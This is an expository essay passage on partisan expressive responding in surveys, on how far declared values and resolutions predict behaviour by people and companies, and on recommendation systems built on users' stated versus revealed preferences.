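In 2008 a third group received no money but saw a message saying that accurate answers were really important to the research. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for those offered payment and 9.9 for those offered neither. Asking for accuracy seems to have worked about as well as paying for it. However, these estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall effect of payment runs from about 0.3 to 10.5 points, so payment may have removed anywhere from almost none to almost all of the bias.

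In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also published in 2015, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues modeled a respondent who weighs the pleasure of cheering for her party against the money she could earn by answering correctly. In their experiments, small payments for correct answers and for admitting "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The payments for "don't know" matter because some partisans don't know the answer and, if they must name a figure, may choose one that suits their party.

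This suggests a second explanation for the results, which political scientists call congenial inference. A Democrat in 2008 who has no idea what the unemployment rate is might reason that it must be high because a Republican is president. That is her honest best guess after two seconds' thought. With $2 at stake, she might think for longer and remember that her neighbors found work easily. Payment then makes her answer less partisan by improving her reasoning rather than her honesty.

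### A photograph with one right answer

To separate lying from biased guessing, researchers need a question that people can answer without guessing. One arose in January 2017, when Donald Trump's press secretary claimed that Trump's first inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. In *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, Schaffner and Luks (2017) describe a survey of 1,388 American adults that they ran over the next two days and published as a journal article in 2018. Respondents saw a photograph of Trump's crowd beside one of Barack Obama's much larger crowd. Half had to say which photograph was from which inauguration, and the other half had to say which showed more people.

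| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Nonvoters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inauguration is which? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photo has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

Someone who had never seen the photographs could sincerely guess that Trump's crowd was bigger, so many of the answers in the first row may be guesses that favored the respondent's own side. Guessing can't explain the second row, because respondents could see the answer. If about 3 percent of people get such a question wrong through carelessness, roughly 12 percent of Trump voters denied what they could see. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) reports a replication in which Republicans were again more likely than Democrats to choose the wrong photograph.

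Researchers can also check survey answers against public records. After Republican politicians attacked voting by mail in 2020, Enrijeta Shino and colleagues asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizable share of the Republicans whose records showed they usually voted by mail said they usually voted in person. Some may have misremembered, but many had presumably learned which answer their side preferred.

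Both studies show that some people misreport facts out of loyalty, but neither can show how common this is on other topics. The photograph question probably misses milder cases, because someone who would skew their estimate of the unemployment rate may be unwilling to deny what they can see in a photograph. On the other hand, the survey took place when a public dispute about those crowds was at its height, so the wrong answer was an unusually clear way to take sides.

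### Beliefs that people hold on to

Other researchers have looked for expressive responding and found little. Adam Berinsky's 2018 study of political rumors found that people who said they believed false rumors mostly did believe them. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes that study alongside newer work by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar, who let respondents choose news sources to help them answer factual questions. Respondents chose sources with the same slant as the news they followed in daily life, as one would expect if their beliefs were sincere.

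Graham and Yair (2023) tested whether people who said that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election believed it, using methods that included bets and a list experiment. They found minimal expressive responding. People who were confident that the claim was true tended to remain confident over time, unlike those who were confident in Trump's earlier claim that millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Graham and Yair conclude that expressive responding varies from one belief to another.

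Another approach is to ask about falsehoods that the researchers have made up. Nobody can have heard these stories before, so a partisan who reports hearing and believing those that damage the other side, but not matching ones that damage her own, is likely to be cheering for her side or reasoning with a bias. Erik Nisbet, Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond included such stories in a survey that questioned people eight times during and after the 2020 campaign. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from CCPP, Nisbet's research center at Northwestern University, concludes that they do. People mostly responded similarly to the two kinds of invented story, which suggests that expressive responding was fairly rare.

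After Trump returned to office in 2025, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative, which looked like cheering. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 adults to forecast economic statistics that the government had not yet released, and offered some of them $2 for a correct forecast. The gap between the parties was 0.44 standard deviations without the offer and 0.38 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Those offered money spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but they wrote down much the same reasons as those who weren't.

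Graham's 2026 review combines 44 studies from 25 articles. According to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, attempts to reduce expressive responding shrank measured partisan bias by about 25 percent on average. The average gap between the parties fell from about 19 percent of the answer scale to about 14 percent. This is the best single estimate so far, and it suggests that most of the disagreement is real. The 25 percent figure may be somewhat too low, since some of the attempts were probably too weak to stop all expressive responding.

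### Why the designs disagree

A serious objection to paying for correct answers is that it may reward people for guessing what the researcher thinks is true. A man who sincerely believes the 2020 election was stolen probably also believes that the professor running the survey disagrees. If she offers him $2 for the correct answer, he can say the election was fair and collect the money without changing his mind. The gap between the parties' answers will shrink because he has become less honest, and the researcher will conclude that his earlier answer was insincere.

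This objection is weaker for the unemployment rate, because the question can ask for the official figure. It is strongest for rumors and conspiracy theories, whose believers often distrust official sources. Some researchers avoid paying for answers on these topics. Bets on future events largely avoid the problem, because the researcher doesn't know the answer either.

Forecasts have a different weakness. As with expressive voting, what matters is the expected price of cheering. If e is the satisfaction of giving the partisan answer and m is the payment, a person cheers when

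e > m × (chance that her honest answer is right − chance that the partisan answer is right).

If she knows the unemployment rate, her honest answer is almost certain to be right and the partisan one almost certain to be wrong, so cheering costs her almost the full $2. If her honest forecast has a 30 percent chance of being right and the partisan one 20 percent, cheering costs her only 20 cents. Graham's forecasting experiment may therefore have given people little reason to stop cheering. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Prior and colleagues found that a request worked about as well as money. The two experiments that varied the size of the payment also found no convincing sign that larger payments did more.

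The methods also target different motives. A list experiment removes the pressure of being overheard but leaves the private enjoyment of siding with one's party. None of the list experiments in Graham's review found expressive responding, which could mean that party loyalty doesn't depend on an audience, or that lists are too imprecise to detect expressive responding. Payment counters both motives but also encourages people to think harder. Researchers have mostly used each method on the topics that suit it, such as payment for questions about economic statistics, so they can't easily tell whether a result comes from the method or the topic.

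Both leading explanations predict more expressive responding among committed partisans, because they care more, and among educated people, because they know which answer helps their side. Graham's review found neither pattern. Prior and colleagues did find that payment and appeals had more effect on people who knew more about politics, but political knowledge is different from education.

Ariel Malka and Mark Adelman raise a more basic doubt in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022). They say there is only limited and ambiguous evidence that people answer insincerely on divisive political matters. They also argue that the loyalty behind such answers drives people's political behavior, so removing it from a survey has drawbacks. A man who says an election was stolen, but doesn't believe it, may still join the protest. Graham objects that this doesn't make him a believer. Both points seem right,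 because his answer may predict which side he will act for even though it is a poor measure of what he thinks happened.

### A value statement has no correct answer to pay for

A researcher can offer $2 for the correct unemployment rate, but she can't judge whether "I care about the environment" is true unless she already knows what the speaker values. The payment studies show that group loyalty affects answers about facts, so they apply to value statements only by analogy. List experiments don't need a correct answer, so researchers can use them to test attitudes directly, but only to detect how people change their answers to present themselves to others.

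Value statements may involve more display than partisans' answers to factual questions. Most Trump voters would not deny what a photograph showed, but someone who overstates her concern for the environment has no such plain evidence to contradict. But value statements could instead involve less display, because people asked about values have less need to misreport anything to show loyalty. A Trump supporter asked only about crowd sizes has to give a false answer to show his support, whereas if the survey asks whether he supports Trump, he can truthfully say yes.

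Some evidence favors this second possibility. People often label opinions they share as facts. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham describes a study with Yair in which people's labels became less partisan, though no more accurate, when they could also say whether they agreed with the statements. They apparently wanted to express an opinion, and had less reason to do it through the labels once they could do it openly.

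Answers also depend on whether the question is about the respondent or the country. *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding* (2025) uses daily Gallup polls to show that partisanship affects people's answers about the national economy more than their answers about their own finances. By analogy, "I care about the environment" may signal partisanship less than "The country should do more for the environment" does. But people have more to gain in reputation from statements about themselves, so rewording a question to reduce one kind of signaling may increase the other.

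A researcher could get around the lack of a correct answer by paying the flyer for accurately predicting how many flights she will take next year, which can be checked. A forecast of six would show that she expects to keep flying, but not that she was insincere about the environment.

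## What people and organizations do after declaring a value

We can check an aspiration only against what the speaker does next, whereas we can check a description against what was already true when she gave it. If someone who took six flights last year says "I care about the environment" as a resolution, those flights may be her reason for making it, and the relevant evidence is whether she flies less from now on.

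### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt observes that people want things and also want to have, or not to have, certain wants. He calls the latter second-order desires, which are a kind of meta-preference.

Some second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, are fairly idle. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to crave their drug so as to understand them better, but has no wish to take it. A second-order volition is more serious, because the person wants a particular desire to move him to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants to act on the second desire, though he never does. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same cravings but doesn't care which desire he acts on. Both addicts take the drug, so we couldn't tell them apart from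 a record of what they took.

The flyer's resolution could be of either kind. She might like the idea of being someone who is upset by melting glaciers, as long as this doesn't affect her trip to Lisbon. Or she might want her concern to determine what she books. In that case, by Frankfurt's reasoning, she must already have some of that concern, because a person can't coherently want a desire to determine what she does unless she already has it. A sincere resolution of the second kind therefore describes her partly accurately, even if she keeps breaking it.

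Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people at an earlier stage, who are trying to acquire a value they only partly grasp. Katsafanas (2019) retells Callard's example of two students in a music class in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without coming to appreciate music. Jane wants the grade too, but she would refuse a shortcut that didn't also help her appreciate music. She doesn't love music yet and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She also can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to gain from the class.

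Callard thinks Jane acts on a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic. Part of it appeals to the person Jane is now, but only the person she is becoming will fully understand the rest. Callard's paper *Proleptic Reasons* argues that learning to value something new can't be a way of satisfying the values one already has. Katsafanas is not convinced. He used to hate running, but he liked being outside and clearing his mind, so he kept at it until he loved running itself. He had ordinary reasons at every stage, and only the balance among them changed.

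Whoever is right about Jane's reasons, her case complicates the earlier point that vague statements are weak signals. Someone who only partly understands a value can't state it precisely, so vagueness can come from honest aspiration as well as from evasion. The shortcuts a person would refuse are a better guide to which it is. If the flyer would be as happy to have her friends wrongly believe she had stopped flying as to actually stop, she is in Brad's position.

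### Samantha apologizes again

In a *Book Review* of *Aspiration*, Hartman credits Callard with the objection to Frankfurt that endorsing a desire doesn't necessarily make it stronger. On Callard's view, inner conflict eases only as a person gradually acquires the new value, and in the meantime she will often fail. White's *Backsliding and Bad Faith* (*Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy*, 2023) considers who she is when she fails.

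White gives the example of Samantha, who has spent too much of her life apologizing when she wasn't wrong and announces that she won't be that person anymore. Then tempers rise and she apologizes. Samantha hasn't changed by the standard of a character in Sartre's play *No Exit*, who holds that only people's actions show what they are made of.

White distinguishes two parts of a person's identity. One is how she thinks of herself and what she values in herself. The other shapes how situations strike her, including which responses seem called for before she has thought about them. Samantha's resolution changes the first part at once but the second more slowly, so a tense conversation still seems to her to call for an apology. White concludes that Samantha can truthfully say "That's not who I am", but that she should also admit the habit is still hers.

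People in denial may declare a value in the same words as people who are trying to live by it. White imagines a man who stays late at work on the night of a family event he has promised to attend. In one version, he insists that his life is well balanced. In another, he accepts that he is a workaholic and thinks he can't help it. In a third, he is trying to change and feels torn. White accuses the first two of bad faith because the first won't admit his habits and the second won't admit that he can change them.

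All three men stay late, so an outsider who saw only that evening couldn't tell which was which. The trend over several months is more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aspirant like Samantha gives way in eight arguments out of ten during her first month and four out of ten by her sixth, while someone in denial gives way in eight out of ten throughout. Nobody could tell them apart in the first month, but in the sixth the aspirant is about 46 times as likely as the person in denial to give way in exactly four arguments out of ten.

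### Declarations that change behavior

In experiments on induced hypocrisy, people recommend a good practice and then recall their own failures to follow it. Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues (1994) ran one of the best known, with 72 sexually active students in four groups of 18. One group recorded a video speech urging others to use condoms, one listed occasions when they had failed to use them, one did both, and one did neither. All the students then had a chance to buy condoms.

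| What the students did | Share who bought condoms |
|---|---|
| Gave the speech and recalled lapses | 83% |
| Only recalled lapses | 50% |
| Only gave the speech | 33% |
| Neither | 44% |

The speech alone did not help, and the gap between 33 and 44 percent could easily be chance. Students changed their behavior when they had both stated the standard and remembered falling short of it. An earlier experiment with female swimmers measured behavior more directly. Women who signed a poster urging others to take shorter showers and answered questions about their own water use then showered for about 220 seconds on average, compared with about 300 for women who had done neither.

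*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) combined 38 studies, nine of them unpublished, and found that inducing hypocrisy increased both people's intentions to behave well and their good behavior. Recalling lapses could also work without any speech, so the declaration may not be needed. However, *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?* (Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, 2024) found moderate effects in 16 studies that made the standard very prominent, and weak or nonsignificant effects in 19 that didn't. This suggests that the declaration probably contributes if it makes the standard very prominent.

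Researchers are less sure why people respond. The original explanation was that remembering lapses threatens people's good opinion of themselves, but Priolo and colleagues found too few studies that had measured discomfort to determine whether this is right. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect*, a preprint reporting five studies, examines whether people respond instead to having departed from a social norm.

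Declarations can also change behavior without a reminder of past failures. In a field experiment with 2,416 hotel guests, Katie Baca-Motes and colleagues (2013) asked some guests at check-in to commit to environmentally friendly behavior. Guests who made a specific commitment and received a lapel pin were over 25 percent more likely to hang up at least one towel for reuse. They didn't know anyone was tracking their towels. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people who could cheat on taxes in an online game. Ten of the oaths improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

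Just asking people whether they will do something can make them slightly more likely to do it. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests of this effect and found an average increase of 0.24 standard deviations. A survey that asks people about their intentions may therefore make them slightly more likely to do what they say they will.

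### Inviting people to watch

Westra and Kelly (2024) argue in *Natural Born Jerks?* that the threat of shame can be useful to an aspirant who expects to lapse. Earlier, that threat seemed to be a reason for her to keep quiet, because she risks the same shame as a pretender. In their example, Alice finds the arguments for veganism persuasive and senses that her vegan friends are starting to look down on her. On New Year's Day she announces online that she is going vegan, and enjoys the praise. In private she keeps giving in to temptation, until a friend catches her halfway through a meat pizza. The next time she wants one, she remembers the friend's face and orders the vegan version. Eventually the thought of meat disgusts her.

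Westra and Kelly call Alice's announcement a form of ecological control, though many people would call it virtue signaling. Ecological control means regulating oneself by changing one's surroundings instead of resisting each temptation. For example, someone trying to quit drinking can stop going to bars. Alice changes what other people expect of her, so eating meat would now put her reputation at risk. Her announcement also makes her part of a group that chooses restaurants with vegan food.

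The numbers from the environmental group can illustrate how this could work. Suppose the flyer would gain 3 points from a flight she wishes she didn't want. If she has said nothing, she takes it. If she has publicly sworn off flying, she stays home, because the gain is smaller than the expected loss of 4 that kept the uncommitted newcomer quiet. She makes the declaration because it exposes her to this loss, which is what deters a pretender from making it.

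One objection is that Alice will go back to eating meat whenever nobody is looking. Westra and Kelly reply that keeping up such a pretense takes a lot of effort, and that repeated behavior becomes habit, as Aristotle held. They also cite research in which people who rate themselves high in self-control report relying less on inner effort and more on arranging their surroundings. This makes Alice's story plausible, but she is fictional, and the self-control research doesn't show how often public moral declarations lead to lasting change.

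Her method also needs a suspicious audience. If nobody cared whether she kept her word, the announcement would change little. Westra and Kelly note that people in Western studies judge hypocrites especially harshly but people in some more interdependent cultures do not, so the method may work less well there. The value also has to be demanding. If Alice had announced that she supported votes for women, she would have won little praise and taken on almost no new obligations.

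### Declarations that replace action

Declaring a value can also make people less likely to act on it. In a 2001 study, the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some participants a chance to reject blatantly prejudiced statements, then asked whether a hypothetical job would suit one group better than another. In one version, the workplace sounded hostile to women, so participants could prefer a man for the job without seeming sexist. Those who had already rejected the prejudiced statements were more likely to express a discriminatory preference. Psychologists call this moral licensing and have two main explanations for it. People may treat good deeds as credits that offset later bad ones, or as credentials that make a doubtful act look innocent.

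The effect was smaller when other researchers repeated the experiment. Monin and Miller reported a difference of 0.87 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen participant with credentials would show more bias than one without them about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. A replication with more than 3,000 people across many laboratories found a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 54 percent.

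An earlier meta-analysis of 91 studies put the average moral licensing effect at 0.31. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalyzed the evidence and found that the true average could be much smaller, possibly zero. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, point out that the earlier reviews included only studies in which researchers had predicted licensing, which left out most of the experiments in which good behavior led to more of it. When they included these experiments, for a total of 217 results from 31,242 people, the average effect was close to zero.

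| Type of experiment | Average effect, in standard deviations | What the first good act led to |
|---|---|---|
| The later act was bad, such as cheating | 0.25 | More bad behavior |
| The later act was good, such as donating | 0.03 | No clear change |
| A small request for help came before a larger one | 0.44 | More helping |

The third row includes an experiment in which people who agreed to promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The first row may overstate licensing, since the average effect fell to about zero when Ferguson and colleagues corrected for unreported studies. Sample size is part of the problem, because reliably detecting an effect of 0.15 takes about 1,400 people and the studies outside the third row averaged about 140.

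In the task most like making a value statement, participants wrote about themselves using words for moral traits, such as "fair" and "generous". In one study they then gave less to charity, in another they behaved more generously, and in a third, which tried to replicate the first, the writing made no difference.

Being observed may explain some of this disagreement. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments involving 21,770 people. The average licensing effect was 0.65 when others observed the participants and 0.13 when nobody did, or 0.51 and about zero after correction for publication bias. This would explain why many online replications failed. It also suggests that licensing depends more on people's reputation than on their self-image. But individual studies of audiences conflict. Ferguson and colleagues describe one in which licensing occurred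 only when both the good act and the later wrong were public, and another in which it occurred only when the later wrong was private.

Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues (2009) studied people's plans for becoming who they wanted to be, such as a future lawyer's intention to read law journals regularly. They ran three experiments with students, one of which tracked their efforts for a week. Students did less to carry out their intentions when other people had noticed the intentions than when others had ignored them. The effect appeared only among students strongly committed to the identity. A fourth experiment suggested that this happened because having an intention noticed made students feel that they already were, to some extent, the person they hoped to become.

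This directly challenges Westra and Kelly, because the praise Alice enjoys on New Year's Day could satisfy the wish that was supposed to change her diet. However, the samples were small, and the finding hasn't had a replication as large as the one that found a smaller effect than Monin and Miller did. The audience may matter too. Howard Klein and colleagues (2020) found that people who told their goal to someone of higher status were more committed to it and performed better than those who told someone of lower status.

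### Which effect to expect

People seem most likely to act on a declaration when it names a specific act they will do soon. The hotel guests had towels to hang up that day, and the people who swore to be honest were about to fill in a tax form. Gollwitzer's students, by contrast, were working toward an identity that takes years to acquire, and recognition from others could make them feel they already partly had it. A reminder of past failures also helps, perhaps because people find it hard to feel they have already become careful while listing the times they weren't.

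An audience can encourage either consistency or licensing. Alice's friends know exactly what she promised and can tell if she breaks her promise, whereas the observer in a typical licensing experiment has just seen a good deed and has no particular promise to enforce. This difference could explain why the two sets of results differ, but nobody has shown that it does, and other neat explanations have failed. One was that thinking about one's moral identity leads to consistency while thinking about a particular good deed leads to licensing, but the distinction made no difference in Ferguson and colleagues' data.

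Most of these experiments also end within an hour or so. They can show whether someone behaves a little worse just after looking good, but they are too short to detect a change like Alice's, who took months to lose her taste for meat. The same person could briefly feel licensed to behave worse and still slowly change their habits.

### What companies say about themselves

A company that publishes its values, as many AI developers now do, lets outsiders compare them with its conduct. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2015) found that about 85 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had a section on corporate values on their websites. The most common values were innovation, integrity and respect. They detected no relation between the values a company proclaimed and its performance. But in a separate survey of employees, they found that companies did better when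 staff considered managers honest and thought their actions matched their words.

Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull (2020) collected official value statements from more than 500 large companies and used employee reviews on Glassdoor to measure how well each company lived up to its values. By this measure, companies that listed a value did no better on it than companies that didn't. People who post reviews may not be typical employees, but that would hide a real relationship only if the reviews were very misleading.

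People learn almost nothing about a company's current culture from its list of values, as signaling models predict for a statement that is free to make and that most companies make. Integrity, for example, was on about two-thirds of the lists that Sull and colleagues collected.

These comparisons fairly test whether the lists describe companies as they are, but they are poorly suited to judging the lists as aspirations. Suppose some companies list integrity because they are proud of theirs, and others because a scandal convinced them they need more. Taken together, the two groups could get the same ratings from employees as companies that don't list it, even if the second group later improved a great deal. To find out whether companies improve after adopting a value, researchers would have to follow them from the day they adopted it.

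### Talk that runs ahead of action

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen (2013) argue that a gap between what a company says about its social responsibility and what it does can be useful. Once a company publishes an ambition, customers and journalists can hold the company to it, and employees may start to treat it as a standard for their own work. If critics punished every gap as hypocrisy, companies would announce only what they had already achieved, and their statements would put no pressure on them to improve. Christensen and colleagues draw on the organization theorist James March, who suggested that a bad man with good intentions may be trying out the possibility of becoming good.

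Some evidence suggests that organizations can become more committed to a value after declaring it. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert (2012) studied banks that had adopted the Equator Principles, a set of social and environmental standards for financing large projects. People in the field said that commitments made largely for show had led banks to take the standards more seriously. These were participants' own accounts, however, and people at a bank have reasons to present its history as moral progress.

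Critics reply that aspirational talk can also protect a company from pressure to change. Peter Winkler, Michael Etter and Itziar Castelló (2020) describe a vicious circle in which a company's talk mainly persuades the company itself. They think aspirational talk does more good when outsiders can openly dispute it. Westra and Kelly similarly argue that Alice needs skeptical friends.

Companies that miss their climate targets can face little scrutiny. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that came due in 2020. Eighty-eight companies (about 8 percent) missed their targets, and another 320 (31 percent) stopped reporting on theirs. The other 633 met theirs, though they may have chosen targets they expected to meet anyway. Companies had received better press coverage and higher environmental ratings when they announced their targets. Only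 three of the 88 failures attracted media coverage, and the researchers found no significant reaction from investors. A company that expects praise for setting a target and little attention if it misses has little to lose by announcing one it doesn't intend to meet.

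## Recommendation systems built on what users say they ideally want

Researchers have tried building recommendation systems that act on the ideals their users state. A recommendation system chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees next. Most recommendation systems learn from engagement, meaning clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. They therefore follow revealed preferences, or what people's choices suggest they want, rather than stated preferences, or what people say they want.

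Suppose a woman who says she cares about the environment tells a video app she wants to watch climate documentaries, but in the evenings she watches clips of beaches in Thailand. A system that learns from engagement will show her more beaches, while one that follows her stated preference will show her documentaries, which she may or may not be glad to see.

### The article people wish they wanted to read

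Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one system that recommends news articles based on what people actually want to read and another based on what they would ideally want to read. They first showed 898 people posts about 52 articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both preferences from simpler information, namely how likely people say they are to read other articles now or save them for later.

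The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. After each participant rated 42 posts, the models predicted which of ten other articles she most wanted to read and which she would ideally most want to read. Participants were randomly assigned to receive the top "actual" article, the top "ideal" article or one picked by chance. Both tailored recommendations beat the random one on every measure. The two predictions often picked the same article, so the comparison between them uses only the 2,504 people for whom they differed. For these people, the ideal system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, and the actual system was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

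| Measure (ratings on a seven-point scale) | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The ideal system got somewhat fewer clicks and somewhat lower enjoyment, but did better on everything else in the table. The "better off" figures are average ratings, so they don't show how many people benefited. Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who had turned it down, but the benefits were similar among people who had chosen to read it.

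The experiment may have made the ideal system look better than it would in practice. Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten candidate articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them diverged, and these preferences may diverge less for ordinary news. The actual system was also rather weak. In a check on the first group's answers, the ideal system's picks scored about 15 points higher out of 100 on ideal preference, while the actual system's picks scored only about 4 points higher on actual preference. A platform with years of someone's clicks could probably find articles that tempt that person more, so it might lose more than 12 points of engagement by switching to the ideal system.

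### Better off by their own account

The main outcome in this experiment, feeling better off, was self-reported. If the flyer calls documentaries her ideal because it sounds good, she may say that a documentary made her better off for the same reason. The system based on ideals would then score well even if it helped nobody. Participants in the main experiment never stated their ideals directly, but the models had learned about ideals from people who did. If those people exaggerated their taste for serious articles, the exaggeration would have carried over into the recommendations.

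Some of the results suggest that people weren't just trying to look good. They admitted enjoying the ideal articles less, and 60 percent of them declined to read the one they were offered. Declining only meant getting one of the ten articles at random, so accepting would have been an easy way to look serious.

The ideal system's advantage shrinks as the questions get closer to action. It is 0.71 points for feeling better off, 0.39 for time well spent and 0.18 for using the service again, and it reverses when people decide whether to read the article. We would expect this if people were exaggerating, because giving praise takes less effort than reading. We would also expect it if they sincerely wanted to read better articles but found the scandal hard to resist.

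Willingness to pay is a partial check. People have little reason to be embarrassed about offering a low price for a recommendation service, so they have less reason to inflate their answers. The ideal system raised the average offer by 35 cents, or 19 percent. However, nobody had to pay, and people often behave less admirably when a choice is real. Charging users, or recording who came back over several months, would provide much stronger evidence.

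### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied existing feeds in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

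Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The ranking also favored tweets that were angrier and more hostile to the user's political opponents. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking, so for politics at least, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

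Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each user rated highest out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

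This challenges the expectation that stated preferences are nobler than clicks. In a Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues, ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, as we would expect if people favor their group on impulse but reject that impulse on reflection. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their own political side more deliberately.

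The simulation could only reorder about twenty tweets, half of them selected by engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if there were more to choose from. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. But nobody used either simulated feed, so we don't know whether people would have been happier with them after a month.

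### Designing a feed for somebody else

A person describing her ideal feed may want to sound thoughtful, which can bias her answer. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this bias by having people design a feed for an invented person. The 20 participants, all aged 19 to 24, chose a persona such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, described the values that should guide that person's feed, and arranged posts from a set of 15. Participants then compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by their Facebook engagement.

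Participants' feeds ranked trustworthy sources higher and resembled the engagement ranking even less than random orderings did. Most participants preferred their own version. Eleven of them mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a guiding value, and only five mentioned entertainment.

Four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, and one of them reasoned that a company wants people to stay on its site as long as possible. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable. This problem would affect any system that relies on users to identify what fits their ideals, because people can sincerely want accurate news without being able to recognize it.

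The study can't show how common it is for people's clicks to conflict with their ideals, because the researchers excluded four people who showed no such gap. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet. People had a minute to scroll through eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They counted as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post while scrolling but gave that type of post no more than one coin. Someone with no preferences might give six posts one coin each and the other two posts two coins each. She could then count as having a gap after a single click, even though she had never said she disliked anything.

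Choosing posts for a persona gave participants less reason to flatter their own tastes, but they were still explaining their choices to an interviewer and may have wanted to seem fair-minded. They were also judging what a stranger ought to see, which is not necessarily what they hoped to enjoy themselves. One participant left out a post on a dark topic because the persona didn't "need to deal with something like this."

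Participants' feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement ranking did, whereas Milli's Twitter users, who rated tweets for themselves, mostly rejected those from the other political side. The studies used different people and posts, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, people may recommend more political balance for others than they want for themselves.

### How engagement can rise while value falls

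Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform trying only to please its users could still cause screen time they regret, a problem popularly blamed on platforms putting profit first. They compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

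In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and each gets its own value, or utility, from what she watches. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of a clip to her reflective side while she still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each clip, that her reflective side wants another.
- p is the chance that a clip hooks her impulsive side, so that she watches the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

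If she opens the app at all, the average length of her session, in clips, is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and its average net value to her reflective side is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the clips she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. She gets nothing from these extra clips and gives up W for each one.

Suppose v is 1.6, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants to watch five clips on average. The platform then makes its clips harder to stop watching, but no better.

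| Moreishness (p) | Clips watched | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

If a company measures only session length, each change that lengthens sessions looks like an improvement until a user suddenly stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement always gives the user zero net value.

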